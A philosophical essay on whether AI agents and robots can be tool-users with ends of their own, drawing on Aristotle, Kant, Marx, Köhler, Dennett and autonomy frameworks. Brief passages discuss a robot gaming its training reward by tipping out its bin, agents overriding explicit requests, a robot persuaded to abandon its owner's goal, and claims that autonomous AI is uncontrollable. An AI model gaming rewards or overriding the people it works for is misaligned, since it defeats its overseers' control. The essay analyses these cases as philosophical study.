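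The robot meets the four conditions of use fairly well. The goal was to get the bucket, and the robot selected the stick because the stick could help it do that. It controlled the stick as it reached, and getting the bucket counted as success. If a crow had done the same, hardly anyone would hesitate to say that the crow used the stick.

A doubter can point out that, beyond what we see in one reach, we know crows get hungry and look after their young, so we expect them to want things. But this background mainly helps to show that a crow has a goal and what the goal might be. It doesn't change what the crow does with the stick. The researchers told the robot to fetch the bucket, so we can hardly doubt what the goal is, though we can doubt whether it is the robot's own.

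One may also doubt how much of the selection was the robot's, because the researchers gave it a general method for recognising tools. They hadn't trained it on the stick, however, and people also get general abilities from evolution and upbringing, yet we still say that they choose their tools. The researchers would have made the selection themselves if they had programmed the robot to use the cleaning stick.

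*Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning*, from 2026, examines how a robot could tell which object is suitable as a tool. It begins with a TV remote that has fallen under a sofa. A book is too short to reach it, a crowbar is too heavy, and a chair won't fit in the gap, but a rolling pin or a selfie stick might work. Recognizing this requires knowing which physical properties matter for the task and whether a particular object has them. The researchers found that robots selected tools more reliably when the method identified which features affected the result and linked them to the tools' physical properties.

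This is quite close to what the causal criterion requires. A robot that has learned that length matters and colour doesn't should choose a long blue stick over a short red one, even if every earlier success involved something red. However, using tools for purposes nobody intended is still difficult for robots.

### How an AI agent calls software

An AI agent has no arm, so it may be less obvious that it applies anything. Suppose a gardener asks an agent whether last April was wetter than the April before, and the developer has given it three functions: a rainfall archive, a calculator and a program that sends email.

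1. The developer's software gives the language model a description of each function, with its name, what it does and what information it needs. The archive, for instance, needs a place and two dates. The gardener's request is part of the same input.
2. The model chooses a function. It writes the name of the archive in a fixed format, followed by the arguments, which are the gardener's town and the dates 1 and 30 April.
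3. Another program recognises the format and runs the archive. The model only writes text, and can't run anything by itself.
4. The result goes back into the model's input. Here it is an error message: the town has no weather station, and the nearest one is 8 km away.
5. The model revises its plan. It writes a new call with the name of the nearby station, and then another for the previous year.
6. It gets back two lists of 30 daily figures and sends them to the calculator, which returns totals of 61 mm and 48 mm.
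7. The model writes an answer for the gardener instead of another call: last April was wetter by 13 mm, at a station 8 km from her town.

Developers can add to this basic loop. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that learn from feedback by reflecting on their own attempts, a technique called "verbal reinforcement". It also recommends checking results, because errors accumulate over long tasks.

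The program that runs the archive does whatever the text specifies and has no part in choosing. This answers a possible objection to step 3, that the program is the one using the archive. It is like a friend who moves the pieces for a chess player who can't move her arms. When she says "knight to f3" and the friend moves the knight, she is still the one playing, because she decides which move to make and how to respond to her opponent.

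So this agent meets the four conditions for much the same reasons as the bookkeeper's agent. It selects the archive over the email program, and it treats the error as a failure that needs a different call. A script that always looked up the same town and printed the result would also give the archive a place and dates, but it would select nothing and would not react to the error.

The causal criterion gives a more demanding test, which can show whether an agent chooses a function only for its name. The developer could swap the descriptions of the archive and the calculator without changing their names, or let the archive return temperatures instead of rainfall. An agent that chose functions for what they do should follow the new descriptions and treat a day's "rainfall" of minus 2 as a sign that something is wrong. If the agent carried on as before, that would be a reason to doubt that it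 was selecting means at all.

### The car without a driver

None of these tests determines whose goal the system is pursuing. *The Things We Do* quotes an example from Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply to Taylor, in which a car chases a man. Whether a person or a set of mechanical controls steers the car makes no difference to predicting where it will go next. But if a person is driving, the goal is the driver's and the car is the instrument. If there are only mechanical controls, the goal might belong to the car or to whoever sent it.

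The marionette that fooled the infants raises the same problem. We can easily predict its movements by assuming that it wants to cross the stage, but the experimenter holding the threads is the one who wants it to cross. A careful defender of the view can look for the threads and count the experimenter as part of the system. This won't help with a robot whose builders set its goal last year and are no longer involved.

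An observer can at least sometimes distinguish what a machine works toward from what its owner wants. The control theorist William Powers argued in *Analysis of Purposive Systems* that a natural control system can be organised only around the effects on its own inputs, not around the effects that interest an observer. A thermostat is similar. The householder wants a warm room, but the thermostat keeps its sensor near 20 degrees. If a candle is burning under the sensor, the thermostat will leave the heating off even as the room gets cold. This difference doesn't show that the goal of keeping the sensor warm belongs to the thermostat in any interesting sense.

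In "Machine Learning, Functions and Goals" (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin gives a reason to think that some machines have goals in a fuller sense. He compares two ways of training a system. In supervised learning, the system gets examples with the correct answers. A network that labels photographs as cats or dogs improves one label at a time, and its label for one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, gets a reward and becomes more likely to do what leads to more reward. In a maze, turning left may bring no immediate reward but lead to a corridor that contains one. Training can then make the system more likely to turn left because of what that turn makes possible later.

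Butlin thinks this difference justifies calling systems of the second kind agents. Reinforcement learning responds to an output's instrumental value, meaning how useful it is for getting something else. The system learns to exploit the effects of its own actions, which labelling photographs doesn't require. In a later paper, "Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency", he argues that systems which also use a model of their surroundings to search ahead can act for reasons, in a reasonable sense of the phrase. A maze robot of this kind could compare the two corridors before it moved.

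This puts a condition on a system's past that the intentional stance does not. Suppose a random process produced an exact copy of the maze robot's program. The copy would behave the same way, and the same agent model would predict its behavior equally well. But no rewarded left turn in its past would have helped produce its tendency to turn left. If the history matters, we can't tell from prediction alone whether the copy has a goal in Butlin's sense. Some people will find it hard to believe that one of two identical robots could have a goal while the other lacks it.

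Butlin's account also gives a reason to treat the litter robot differently from the burst pipe. The robot tips out its bin because doing so led to more points during training, whereas the results of past leaks play no part in why the pipe leaks. So there is a fairly good case that the robot uses the bin for an end that none of its engineers has. Someone who thinks an end must matter to whoever has it can accept all of this and still ask whether the points matter to the robot.

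## The view that a thing can use and be used at the same time

When a bookkeeper asks an AI agent to check some invoices and the agent runs a calculator program, the bookkeeper may be using the agent while the agent uses the calculator. The friends who stood on each other's shoulders took turns as user and instrument, but the agent would be both at once. If so, the fact that people use machines doesn't show that machines use nothing.

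### Aristotle's lookout

In the *Politics* (book I, chapter 4), Aristotle divides instruments into lifeless and living ones. He counts both a ship's rudder and its lookout as the helmsman's instruments, because he regards an assistant in any craft as a kind of tool. He describes a slave as a living piece of property and, like other assistants, an "instrument for instruments".

Jowett, in *The Politics of Aristotle* (1885), takes the Greek phrase to mean that the slave comes before the tools, as the link between them and the master, so the master uses the slave, who uses the loom. He rejects another possible reading, that a slave replaces other tools.

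Jowett also points out that Aristotle applies the same phrase to the hand, so a thing can fit the phrase without being a user. A weaver's hand comes between her and the shuttle, but it is the weaver who picks the shuttle for what it can do. Suppose the lookout has a pole for testing the depth of the water. Unlike the hand, he decides when to put it in and what the result means, while the helmsman stands at the other end of the ship and never touches the pole. So the lookout is using the pole even while the helmsman is using him.

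Aristotle also says that if shuttles could weave by themselves, masters would have no need of slaves. Nobody would then stand between the master and the shuttle. A robot that wove with an ordinary shuttle would instead take the slave's place between them. An AI agent that chooses among several programs is more like this robot than like the self-moving shuttle.

None of this justifies slavery. Aristotle also calls the lookout an instrument, and the lookout may be a free man working for pay, so being an instrument can't be what makes it right to own somebody. Aristotle needs the further claim, made in his next chapter, that some people can follow reasoning but have no reason of their own, and are better off with a master. A person's place in a chain of use is no evidence for that claim. Someone captured in war could be weaving for a master the next day, with the same powers of reasoning as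 before.

Aristotle later concedes that some slaves are not slaves by nature, and Jowett complains that he never reconciles this with his earlier claims. Lockwood (2007), in *Is Natural Slavery Beneficial?*, reports another inconsistency that commentators have found. Aristotle's works on ethics say that master and slave have no common benefit, whereas the *Politics* says that natural slavery is good for both. Even if some people did reason badly, that would be a reason to help them rather than own them.

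### Kant's mason

Kant's Formula of Humanity tells us to treat the humanity in any person always as an end and "never merely as a means". The word "merely" matters because Kant does not object to people using one another. In one of his examples, a man uses a mason to build a house, and the mason uses the man to get money. The use is mutual, unlike in Aristotle's chain, where it goes only one way.

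The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* reports that Kant also thinks someone can treat herself merely as a means, for instance by lying, but describes this as difficult to understand. If he is right, Socrates was wrong to say that the user and the thing used are always different. But the mason's case doesn't depend on Kant's claim.

Philosophers disagree about what turns using a person into merely using them. Kerstein (2023), in *Notes to Treating Persons as Means*, discusses Ronald Green's proposal that we may use people's bodies or talents mainly as instruments of our purposes, as long as they could impartially accept the way we do it. Kerstein replies that this looks too permissive, because on some people's view a healthy person could impartially accept losing his life so that five others can live. Whichever test is right, it concerns how one person treats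 another, not whether the person being used is also a user, so the mason was still using his trowel even if the man cheats him out of his wages.

Kant's formula protects beings that can set ends for themselves. A machine with only assigned ends might use a screwdriver without coming under that protection. So calling machines users would not by itself give them rights, at least on Kant's view.

### A woman, a chatbot and a medical agent

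Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) apply the idea to software in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define an agent's user as the entity, human or AI, that makes the initial request for the agent's services. They conclude that an agent "can simultaneously be a user and be used". In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot asks a specialised medical agent for information.

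Suppose a woman wants to know whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets, and the medical agent looks the drugs up in a database.

| User | What it uses | What for |
|---|---|---|
| The woman | The chatbot | To find out whether she can take the ibuprofen |
| The chatbot | The medical agent | To get information for its answer |
| The medical agent | The drug database | To find out how the two drugs interact |

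The last row goes beyond Feng and colleagues' example. A database is not an agent, but the medical agent can select it and send it the names of the drugs, just as the gardener's agent called the rainfall archive.

The medical agent might also ask the chatbot which tablets the woman takes. Feng and colleagues say that this wouldn't make the agent the chatbot's user, because the agent didn't make the original request. Their rule suits their purpose of helping developers decide how much to involve a user. They distinguish five roles for the user, from an operator who makes most of the decisions to an observer, and it would be confusing if the user kept changing.

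However, the rule is too strict as a general account of use. If a man calls a plumber and the plumber asks him to hold a torch, the plumber is using the man while he holds it, even though the man made the initial request. If the medical agent similarly uses the chatbot to get a missing fact, it seems to be using the chatbot, whoever started the conversation.

The rule can also count too many things as users. A developer could program the chatbot to forward every message that contains the word "tablet". It would still make the initial request to the medical agent, but it would select nothing. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that some people deny that software can have true intentions, and they use "intention" broadly to mean whatever prompts an action. So their definition identifies which party has the role of user, but not whether that party is a user in the sense that a carpenter is.

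They measure an agent's autonomy by how far its developers designed it to work without its user's involvement, and the user can be another AI. A medical agent that needed the chatbot's approval for every search would therefore have little autonomy, even if no person had checked on either of them for a month.

It is less clear whether the woman uses the medical agent. By Feng and colleagues' definition she doesn't, because the request came from the chatbot. She also didn't select the agent and may not know it exists. Someone who uses a thing doesn't automatically use everything that thing uses. For example, someone who posts a letter uses the postal service, but it would be odd to say that she uses the particular van that carries the letter.

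But suppose the woman had told the chatbot to consult the medical agent. She would have picked the agent for what it could do, and she would be using it through the chatbot. The chatbot would be using the agent too, if it decided what to ask and whether the answer was good enough. The agent would then have two users at once, so we can't rule out the chatbot as a user just by showing that the woman is one.

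### Dogs, self-driving cars and a bank robbery

If a machine can act as an agent while somebody uses it, there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed for the harm it does. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and Matthias warned of it. Köhler (2020) argues in *Instrumental Robots* that we can handle such cases with the norms we already have for using instruments, including those that are agents.

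Köhler sets a fairly low standard for agency. An agent represents how things are, has a state that specifies how it requires things to be, and acts when the two don't match. He thinks AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, probably meets this standard. It doesn't follow that we can hold the program responsible for what it does, and he assumes that we can't hold any current AI responsible.

Köhler is replying to the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who describes the agency of current robots as supervised. The robot pursues a goal within certain rules, while someone with authority over it can stop it or take control. As Köhler reports the argument, Nyholm concludes that the robot and its supervisor are acting together, so we should look at how collaborators share responsibility. Nyholm compares a passenger who supervises a self-driving car with an adult who robs a bank with a child. The child holds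 the gun and does most of the work, but the robbery was the adult's idea, and the adult would give orders if necessary. Nyholm considers both the adult and the passenger responsible.

Köhler agrees about who is responsible but denies that the car and the passenger are acting together. On Michael Bratman's account, which Köhler thinks suits Nyholm best, two people who walk together, unlike strangers walking side by side, each intend that they walk together, partly because the other does, and both know this. A self-driving car can do its job just as well without such an intention, by aiming to reach an address while the passenger aims to use it to get home. Saying that the passenger is in command doesn't help, because a subordinate who acts together with a superior must also intend the joint activity.

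Köhler thinks the car is more like a working animal. People use horses for travel, dogs to find drugs and cats to catch mice, and these animals are agents too. A trainer who sells a police dog must train it well enough for a handler to control it and warn the handler of the risks. The handler mustn't set it on innocent people. If the dog bites a bystander, we ask whether the trainer or the handler neglected a duty. Köhler would ask the same about the designers and users of a robot, and would hold them to stricter norms because they have more control over it than trainers and handlers have over a dog.

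He also considers machines that nobody can predict. A chess program may choose moves that its designers could not have foreseen, but it won't hurt anyone. Sending an armed robot into battle without knowing what it will do is reckless, and whoever sends it is responsible. If the risk was low and everyone took proper care, Köhler would call the harm an accident. Nobody would be responsible, but there would be no responsibility gap, just as there is none when a well-trained dog does something that no one could have ruled out.

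Suppose a delivery robot knocks over a cyclist. Following Nyholm, we would look for the person who was supervising the robot, as the senior partner in what they did together. Following Köhler, we would ask who made the robot, who was using it, and whether they took enough care. Both approaches will often lead to the same person. Köhler points out that we would ask the questions Nyholm considers important, such as who could have stopped the machine, about an instrument anyway. Köhler's account seems easier to extend to a robot that nobody is watching, since someone could still be responsible for it, just as a person who lets a dangerous dog loose is still responsible for the dog.

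However, people who act together can also use each other. Two removal men carrying a piano upstairs are acting together, and each is also using the other to get it there. So even if engineers someday build robots that can share an intention, people will still be able to use them.

The bank robbery is also a chain of use. Köhler thinks that the adult uses the child as an instrument, and the child plainly uses the gun. So the adult, not the child holding the gun, is responsible for the robbery. Bryson worries that companies will blame their machines to avoid responsibility, but calling a machine a user does not excuse the company that uses it.

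### When the machine employs the worker

Marx thought machines could reverse the usual direction of use. In *Capital*, he says that a craftsman makes use of a tool, whereas in a factory the machine makes use of the worker, and that the means of production employ the worker. A woman who minds a power loom has to work at its speed and mend its threads when they break. Marx also recalls Aristotle's self-moving shuttles, and remarks bitterly that the ancients had not understood that machinery is the surest way to lengthen the working day.

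The loom doesn't seem to be using the woman. It is more accurate to say that the owner uses her through the loom, since a foreman picked her for the job and the owner will sell the cloth. The loom does set her pace, but the tide sets the pace for someone digging up cockles, and the tide isn't using anyone. Marx would probably agree, because he discusses a description of the factory as one vast automaton with the workers as its organs, and says that this is characteristic of capital's use of machinery, not of every possible large-scale use. Although his reversal doesn't make the loom a user, it describes the woman's position well, since her movements now have to fit the machine's.

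An AI agent could do more of the foreman's job. Suppose a letting agency gives an agent a small budget and asks it to find out whether the boiler in an empty flat is leaking. The agent can't go and look, so it advertises the job for £15. Three people reply, and it chooses a student who lives two streets away over a man who would do it for £12 but can't come until Friday. It tells her what to photograph. Her first picture is blurred, so it asks for another before it pays her.

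The AI agent selected the student, directed her and checked the result, which is far more than a loom does. If the chatbot uses the medical agent, it is hard to see why this agent doesn't use the student. The letting agency is using her too, through the software. To explain why she got the job and the cheaper man didn't, we have to mention the AI agent's choice. But if the flat is full of gas when she arrives, or she is never paid her £15, she should complain to the letting agency.

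The student is also using the arrangement, to earn £15, so she is in much the same position as Kant's mason. Nothing in this case suggests that the letting agency is treating her merely as a means. It might be doing so if it knew about the gas and let the software send her in without warning.

### Whether a chain of borrowed ends has to stop

A sceptic can accept what was said about the lookout and the mason but still deny that the machines in the middle use anything. The medical agent searches the database because the chatbot asked it to, and the chatbot asked because the woman did. If she were asking only on her brother's behalf, we would have to go on to him. Eventually we must reach someone who wants the answer, or the chain would be for nothing. Aristotle makes a similar point in the *Nicomachean Ethics* when he says that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, our desire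 would be empty. The sceptic concludes that only the person who has the end uses anything, and that the machines in between just pass her end along.

The chain may have to stop at somebody's own purpose, but that person needn't be the only user. If Ann lends Ben £20 and Ben lends it to Carl, somebody must have had money of their own to begin with, but Carl can still buy lunch with it. But some things can't be passed on like this. If Ann saw an accident and told Ben about it, Ben still hasn't seen it. So we need to know whether using something on another's behalf is more like spending borrowed money or hearing about an accident.

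Chains of people suggest that someone can use a thing for borrowed purposes, just as they can spend borrowed money, since the lookout really does use his pole for the helmsman's purposes. But the sceptic can reply that these people, like the apprentice, have their own reasons for serving someone else's end. The lookout wants his wages, a slave at a loom may be trying to avoid a beating, and Köhler notes that even the child in the bank robbery has goals besides the ones the adult gives it. So chains of people can't show that something with no ends of its own could be a user, and Aristotle's slave supports the case for machines less than he first seems to.

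Suppose that while the medical agent is still working, the woman finds the answer on the leaflet in the tablet box and forgets about the chatbot. The agent rejects a database that covers only children's medicines and picks a better one. According to the sceptic, if nobody else wants the answer, nobody is using the database any more, although nothing has changed in the agent or the database. This isn't absurd, since a man can become an uncle without noticing when his sister has a baby in another country. But if being a user is like being an uncle, it tells us very little about what the agent can do and doesn't help explain why the agent preferred the second database.

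The sceptic could reply that what the medical agent does should be called something else, and that "use" should be kept for those who have a reason of their own. This usage is consistent, but it assumes that a user must have such a reason, which is the first premise of the argument that machines only carry out other people's purposes. The fact that chains of ends must stop somewhere doesn't support that premise.

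Some chains of use don't lead back to a person. When the litter robot tips out its bin, it serves none of its engineers' purposes, so the sceptic has to say either that the robot has a purpose nobody gave it or that it tips out the bin for no purpose.

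## Does autonomy require ends of the machine's own?

The dispute about whether machines can be users depends largely on what would make an end a machine's own. Engineers call many machines autonomous, but that doesn't show that these machines have ends of their own. Engineers often mean only operational autonomy, which even the welding robot in the empty factory has.

### A ticket to Leeds

Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, describe how much a client can leave to a software agent. In close delegation, the client specifies every elementary action. In open delegation, the client asks for a result and leaves the plan to the agent. They explicitly set aside the possibility that the agent has its own goals, so their levels measure only operational autonomy.

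They also distinguish five levels of help. Suppose a woman with a meeting in Leeds asks an agent to buy her a ticket for the 8.15 train.

| Level | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Literal help | Buys a ticket for the 8.15 |
| Overhelp | Buys the ticket and reserves a seat for the journey home |
| Critical help | Finds that the 8.15 isn't running and buys a ticket for the 7.50 |
| Critical overhelp | Buys a ticket for the 7.50 and reserves a seat for the journey home |
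| Hyper-critical help | Finds that the organiser has cancelled the meeting and buys nothing |

The agent that buys nothing overrules an explicit request, but it does so to save the woman money and a pointless journey, so it is still serving her interests. A client can give an agent more and more discretion without the agent ever acquiring an end of its own. But the client gives up some control, since, as Falcone and Castelfranchi note, a more intelligent and autonomous agent obeys less readily and is less likely to produce exactly what the client expected.

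Other writers contrast this kind of autonomy with a stronger one. Castelfranchi's *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995) separates executive from motivational autonomy, and *Autonomy*, by Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, separates independence from the ability to generate goals. Schreiber's *Reconsidering Agency in the Age of AI* (2024) borrows a similar pair from Tom Ziemke. Funk and Coeckelbergh's *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics* (2020) contrasts describing a machine with making a claim about how people should live together.

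| Authors | Weaker kind | Stronger kind |
|---|---|---|
| Castelfranchi | Executive: deciding how to achieve a given goal | Motivational: having goals of one's own |
| Luck and colleagues | Independence: achieving goals without intervention | Generative: producing one's own goals |
| Schreiber | Operational: doing predefined tasks without outside control | Behavioural: acting on intrinsic motivation, internal states or self-imposed goals |
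| Funk and Coeckelbergh | Technical: a description of what a tool does without a person | Human: a normative idea that belongs to human life and society |

These stronger kinds of autonomy differ. Schreiber's definition mentions "internal states", which might cover a cleaning robot that heads for its charger when its battery is low. Schreiber also says that behavioural autonomy presupposes operational autonomy. Nobody could leave to look for another trade without being able to do some things undirected, so the apprentice whose master corrects every stroke is not a clear counterexample. Schreiber may therefore be right that behavioural autonomy requires the capacity to act undirected, even if some people rarely get to exercise it.

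Luck and colleagues treat independence as a matter of degree. Other researchers they cite measure it by an agent's share in making a decision, so an agent that decides alone has complete autonomy and one that only takes commands has none. Luck and colleagues, however, regard the ability to generate goals as all or nothing, and they point out that depending on others doesn't remove it. For example, someone who needs a surgeon to mend her knee still has her own reasons for wanting to walk.

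But a machine that generates a goal does not necessarily have an end of its own. Funk and Coeckelbergh sort tools into six forms, from hand axes to a hypothetical fully autonomous machine. The fifth form includes robots that set some of their own aims while people monitor them. If a man keeps forgetting his door key, such a robot might start playing memory games with him. He never asked for the games, so in one sense the aim is the robot's. But the games are there to help him, as the seat reservation was there to help the woman.

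### The coffee cup and the tyre robot

Luck and d'Inverno tried to make the difference precise in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (1995) with three definitions, each adding to the one before.

- An **object** has a set of attributes, such as being white and made of china, and a set of actions it is capable of, such as holding liquid.
- An **agent** is an object together with at least one goal, where a goal is a state of affairs to bring about in the environment.
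- An **autonomous agent** is an agent together with at least one motivation. A motivation is a desire or preference that can lead it to generate and adopt goals, and that affects how it pursues them.

They wrote these definitions in Z, a language for specifying software. An agent must satisfy $\text{goals} \neq \varnothing$, and an autonomous agent must also satisfy $\text{motivations} \neq \varnothing$, where $\varnothing$ is the empty set.

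By these definitions, a coffee cup becomes an agent when someone pours coffee into it or uses it to hold down a stack of papers, because it then serves that person's purpose. A rock is an agent while a camper is hammering tent pegs with it. Luck and d'Inverno think that such an object satisfies somebody's goal, not that it has a goal inside it. A waiter who sees a half-full cup of tea on a table has to work out whether it is still serving someone's purpose before he clears it away.

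So "agent" here means roughly what "instrument" usually means, whereas Popa used her idea of a minimal agent to distinguish AI systems from hammers. Both writers call a robot an agent, but that doesn't show that they agree it is more than a tool.

Motivations differ from goals. Greed, for example, doesn't describe any state of affairs, but it may give someone the goal of robbing a bank. Luck and d'Inverno introduce motivations so that a chain of agents adopting one another's goals has somewhere to start.

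Luck and d'Inverno imagine a robot with three motivations: achievement (fixing tyres onto cars), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). When its power is low, it may drop the goal of attaching a tyre and generate the goal of recharging. If it is about to overheat, it may decide to pause. They call it autonomous because its goals "are not imposed, but are generated in response to its environment".

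The robot does generate the goal of recharging, but somebody gave it the motivations. The motivation Luck and d'Inverno call achievement seems to be the carmaker's wish for tyres on cars. They describe motivations as non-derivative, meaning that no further goal of the robot's explains them, but an engineer could still have chosen them. The definitions are useful because they direct attention to whatever produces and replaces a system's goals. They don't settle whether that thing belongs to the system, and a programmer couldn't make it do so by labelling a variable "greed".

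### Taking on other people's ends

In 1995, Castelfranchi proposed that an agent keeps control over its goals by "self-interested goal adoption", taking on somebody else's goal only as a means to one of its own. *Bounded autonomy* (2007) reports a related requirement from his book with Rosaria Conte, that an autonomous agent must be able to generate new goals as means to goals it already has.

An employee who sells insurance for a company may fit this description well. She adopts her manager's sales target because she wants her wages, and would drop it if the company stopped paying her. But the company can't pay her to believe that a policy is good value because, as Castelfranchi points out, nobody can change another agent's beliefs with promises or threats.

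The condition seems too strict if it means that autonomous agents are always selfish. A man who stops to help push a stranger's car, and expects nothing in return, hasn't lost control of his goals. Castelfranchi allows for this in later slides, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011), where he says that someone can adopt another's goal for an advantage, for the sake of a shared goal or, rarely, out of altruism. So the condition should say that an autonomous agent takes on other people's ends in light of its own, which can include other people's good.

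The slides also distinguish adopting a goal from having one "imposed/written from outside". Someone who follows an order could disobey it and needs some motive for complying. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees isn't giving an order in this sense, because the thermostat has no motive for complying and can't refuse.

Even with these changes, a very servile machine could meet the condition. Suppose an engineer builds a robot whose only final goal is to do whatever its owner asks. It adopts each of the owner's goals only as a means to its own goal of obeying, as Castelfranchi requires. But it would be odd to call this robot a model of autonomy. A defender of the condition can answer that obedience isn't really the robot's own end, but then we need a criterion for when an end is the robot's own.

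### The robot that guards a sleeper

The simplest criterion is that an end is a system's own if nobody else gave it that end. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), Dennett challenges this idea with a story. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and a hibernation capsule can keep you alive until then. You could put the capsule in a building, but someone might want the land, or the power might fail. So you put it inside a giant robot that can move away from danger and look for energy.

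You will be asleep, so you can't direct the robot. Other sleepers' robots will compete with yours for fuel, and yours must judge when to cooperate with them and when to avoid them. You can't foresee all of this, so you design the robot to form its own plans. It may then do things you wouldn't have wanted. Another robot might even persuade it to put some other project ahead of protecting you.

According to the origin criterion, the robot's ends really belong to the sleeper. Dennett replies that the same reasoning would apply to us. Richard Dawkins had described living bodies as survival machines for genes, which can't themselves look ahead or run from danger. If the robot's ends are only derived from the sleeper's, then ours are only derived from our genes. Dennett accepts that our purposes are derived but denies that this makes them any less real.

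One reply is that genes don't intend anything. The sleeper built the robot in order to wake up in the twenty-fifth century, but no gene ever wanted a body, so nobody uses us the way the sleeper uses the robot. This seems right, and Castelfranchi's *Purposiveness of Human Behavior* helps to explain why. It treats the functions of a behaviour as effects that help to reproduce it, whether or not anyone intends or understands them. Spreading genes is a function of much human behaviour in this sense. But a couple who use contraception have a goal that goes against that function, and it would be strange to say that they are failing at what they are trying to do.

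The reply shows that people pass the origin test, but not that the test is a good one. We pass only because evolution had no plan, and Putnam's example of superintelligent creators reminds us that we might have been designed. If a woman searching for her lost child learned that such creators had made us, she wouldn't conclude that only they had ever wanted the child found.

### Diana's plan

The philosopher Alfred Mele describes a more extreme case in *Free Will and Luck* (2006). A goddess, Diana, lives in a universe where earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything that happens. She wants a certain event to occur in thirty years, so she creates a fertilised egg. She has worked out that an egg with exactly this composition will grow into a man, Ernie, who will think the matter over, decide that a certain action is best, and bring about the event by doing it.

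Mele uses the case to ask about free will. If Diana's plan means Ernie isn't free, it is hard to see why anyone else in a deterministic universe would be, since earlier events determine their actions just as fully. Mele doesn't claim to know whether free will is compatible with determinism.

It is easier to say whether Ernie's end is his own. Suppose the event is the building of a footbridge, and Ernie builds it because his sister nearly drowned at the ford. He and Diana both wanted a bridge, but his reason had nothing to do with her. Although Diana was using him, he was using his hammer for an end of his own, and that can be true even if he was never free to want anything else.

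Ernie's case is a stronger counterexample than the case of the daughter whose parents chose genes that would make her love the piano, because Diana planned one particular act of Ernie's. If his end can still be his own, then designing a machine to do something specific doesn't by itself prevent it from having its own ends.

Where an end came from may still matter in another way. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele describes two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard because she values her work above nearly everything else. Beth doesn't share those values until brainwashers acting for the dean secretly give them to her overnight. The two then care about the same things to the same degree, but Mele thinks only Ann does so autonomously. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to judge for herself what to care about and overrode values she already had.

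Diana didn't override any ends of Ernie's, because he didn't exist before she made him. Engineers who give a new machine its first goals are therefore more like Diana than like the dean. They could override a machine's ends, as the dean overrode Beth's, only if the machine already had ends of its own, so overriding can't be what prevents it from having any.

### Approval and control

A different criterion is endorsement, by which an end is someone's own if they approve of it on reflection, wherever it came from. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt contrasted a drug addict who wishes his craving didn't move him with one who is happy to be an addict. Both act on the craving, but only the second approves of doing so. This criterion explains why an unwilling smoker might disown his wish for a cigarette even though nobody else gave it to him.

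However, Beth may approve of her new values as sincerely as Ann does of hers. The criterion also excludes animals that don't reflect. A dog's wish to chase a squirrel belongs to the dog rather than to its owner, even if the dog has never thought about whether to keep that wish.

Endorsement might be too easy for some machines. Suppose a program judges everything by how likely it is to lead to a win at chess, and someone adds the option of giving up that goal. The program will reject the option because taking it would make winning less likely. It has in a way approved of its goal, but it had nothing else to judge the goal by. A person deciding whether to give up chess can weigh it against her family or her sleep.

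Under a third criterion, an end is the system's own if it governs which other goals the system adopts, keeps and drops. This is close to the role Luck and d'Inverno give to motivations, and it fits the employee, whose need for wages explains why she accepts a sales target.

As it stands, the criterion also fits the servile robot, because obedience governs all its other goals. We can improve it by asking what would happen if the person who assigned the end withdrew it. An employee whose manager drops the sales target still wants to pay her rent, but a servile robot whose owner tells it to stop obeying has nothing left to pursue. The test works only for a system that could respond to the withdrawal, since a torpedo with no radio will also carry on after the navy calls off the attack.

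The table applies the three criteria to five cases.

| System and end | Did nobody else give it the end? | Does it endorse the end? | Does the end govern its other goals, even if others withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thermostat keeping a room at 20 degrees | No, the householder did | No | No, a new setting replaces it |
| A sheepdog herding sheep | No, breeders selected dogs that herd | Probably not, as it may be unable to reflect | Partly: it may herd children when nobody wants it to, but it also wants food and rest |
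| An employee selling insurance | No, her manager did | Only if she thinks the work worth doing | No, but her wish to earn a living does |
| Dennett's robot protecting the sleeper | No, the sleeper did | Possibly, if it can question its plans | Perhaps, though another project could displace it |
| An AI agent checking invoices | No, the bookkeeper did | Unclear, since it could print "I approve" without approving | It governs the steps of the task, but perhaps not after the bookkeeper cancels it |

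All five cases come out the same if we judge by origin, so origin doesn't distinguish a thermostat from a dog that keeps herding when nobody wants it to. The governing role does distinguish them, and seems the best of the three criteria for deciding whether a machine uses things for ends of its own. Endorsement may suit a different purpose, since people usually mean something like it when they say we should respect a patient's decision.

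Someone who thinks an end must matter to whoever has it will require more than a governing role, perhaps feeling or the need to maintain oneself. That is reasonable, but a welding robot could fail all three criteria and still be operationally autonomous. Whether to call such a robot "autonomous" without qualification is partly a choice of words, but it matters when people draw conclusions about whether the machine is dangerous or deserves respect.

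### Bruiger's threshold

Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, draws a conclusion about danger. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A tool reflects the values of the people who make it. A tool-user has values and priorities of its own.
2. A truly autonomous machine would be a tool-user. It would have to be something like an organism, with values such as survival that came out of an evolutionary contest.
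3. People could influence its values only in the limited ways that adults influence children or masters influence animals. So nobody could guarantee that it would be friendly by programming it.
4. An AI is autonomous to the extent that people haven't pre-programmed it, and it is "uncontrollable in the measure it is autonomous".
5. People who want an AI that surpasses them, needs no supervision and remains a loyal servant are therefore asking for things that conflict. They should find the threshold between tool and tool-user and never cross it.

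Bruiger thinks neural networks have already entered an ambiguous zone near the threshold, because their builders can no longer trace how they work. He worries most about machines that can both reprogram themselves through learning and alter themselves physically. A program that modifies itself might cross the threshold without anyone noticing.

The fourth step conflates the two kinds of autonomy. People can lose control of a machine that has no values of its own, as the engineers did with the litter robot. Falcone and Castelfranchi found the same trade-off between autonomy and obedience without considering the agent's own goals at all. Conversely, a hamster has its own priorities but is quite easy to keep in a cage. How hard something is to control depends largely on what it can do, not just on whose ends it has.

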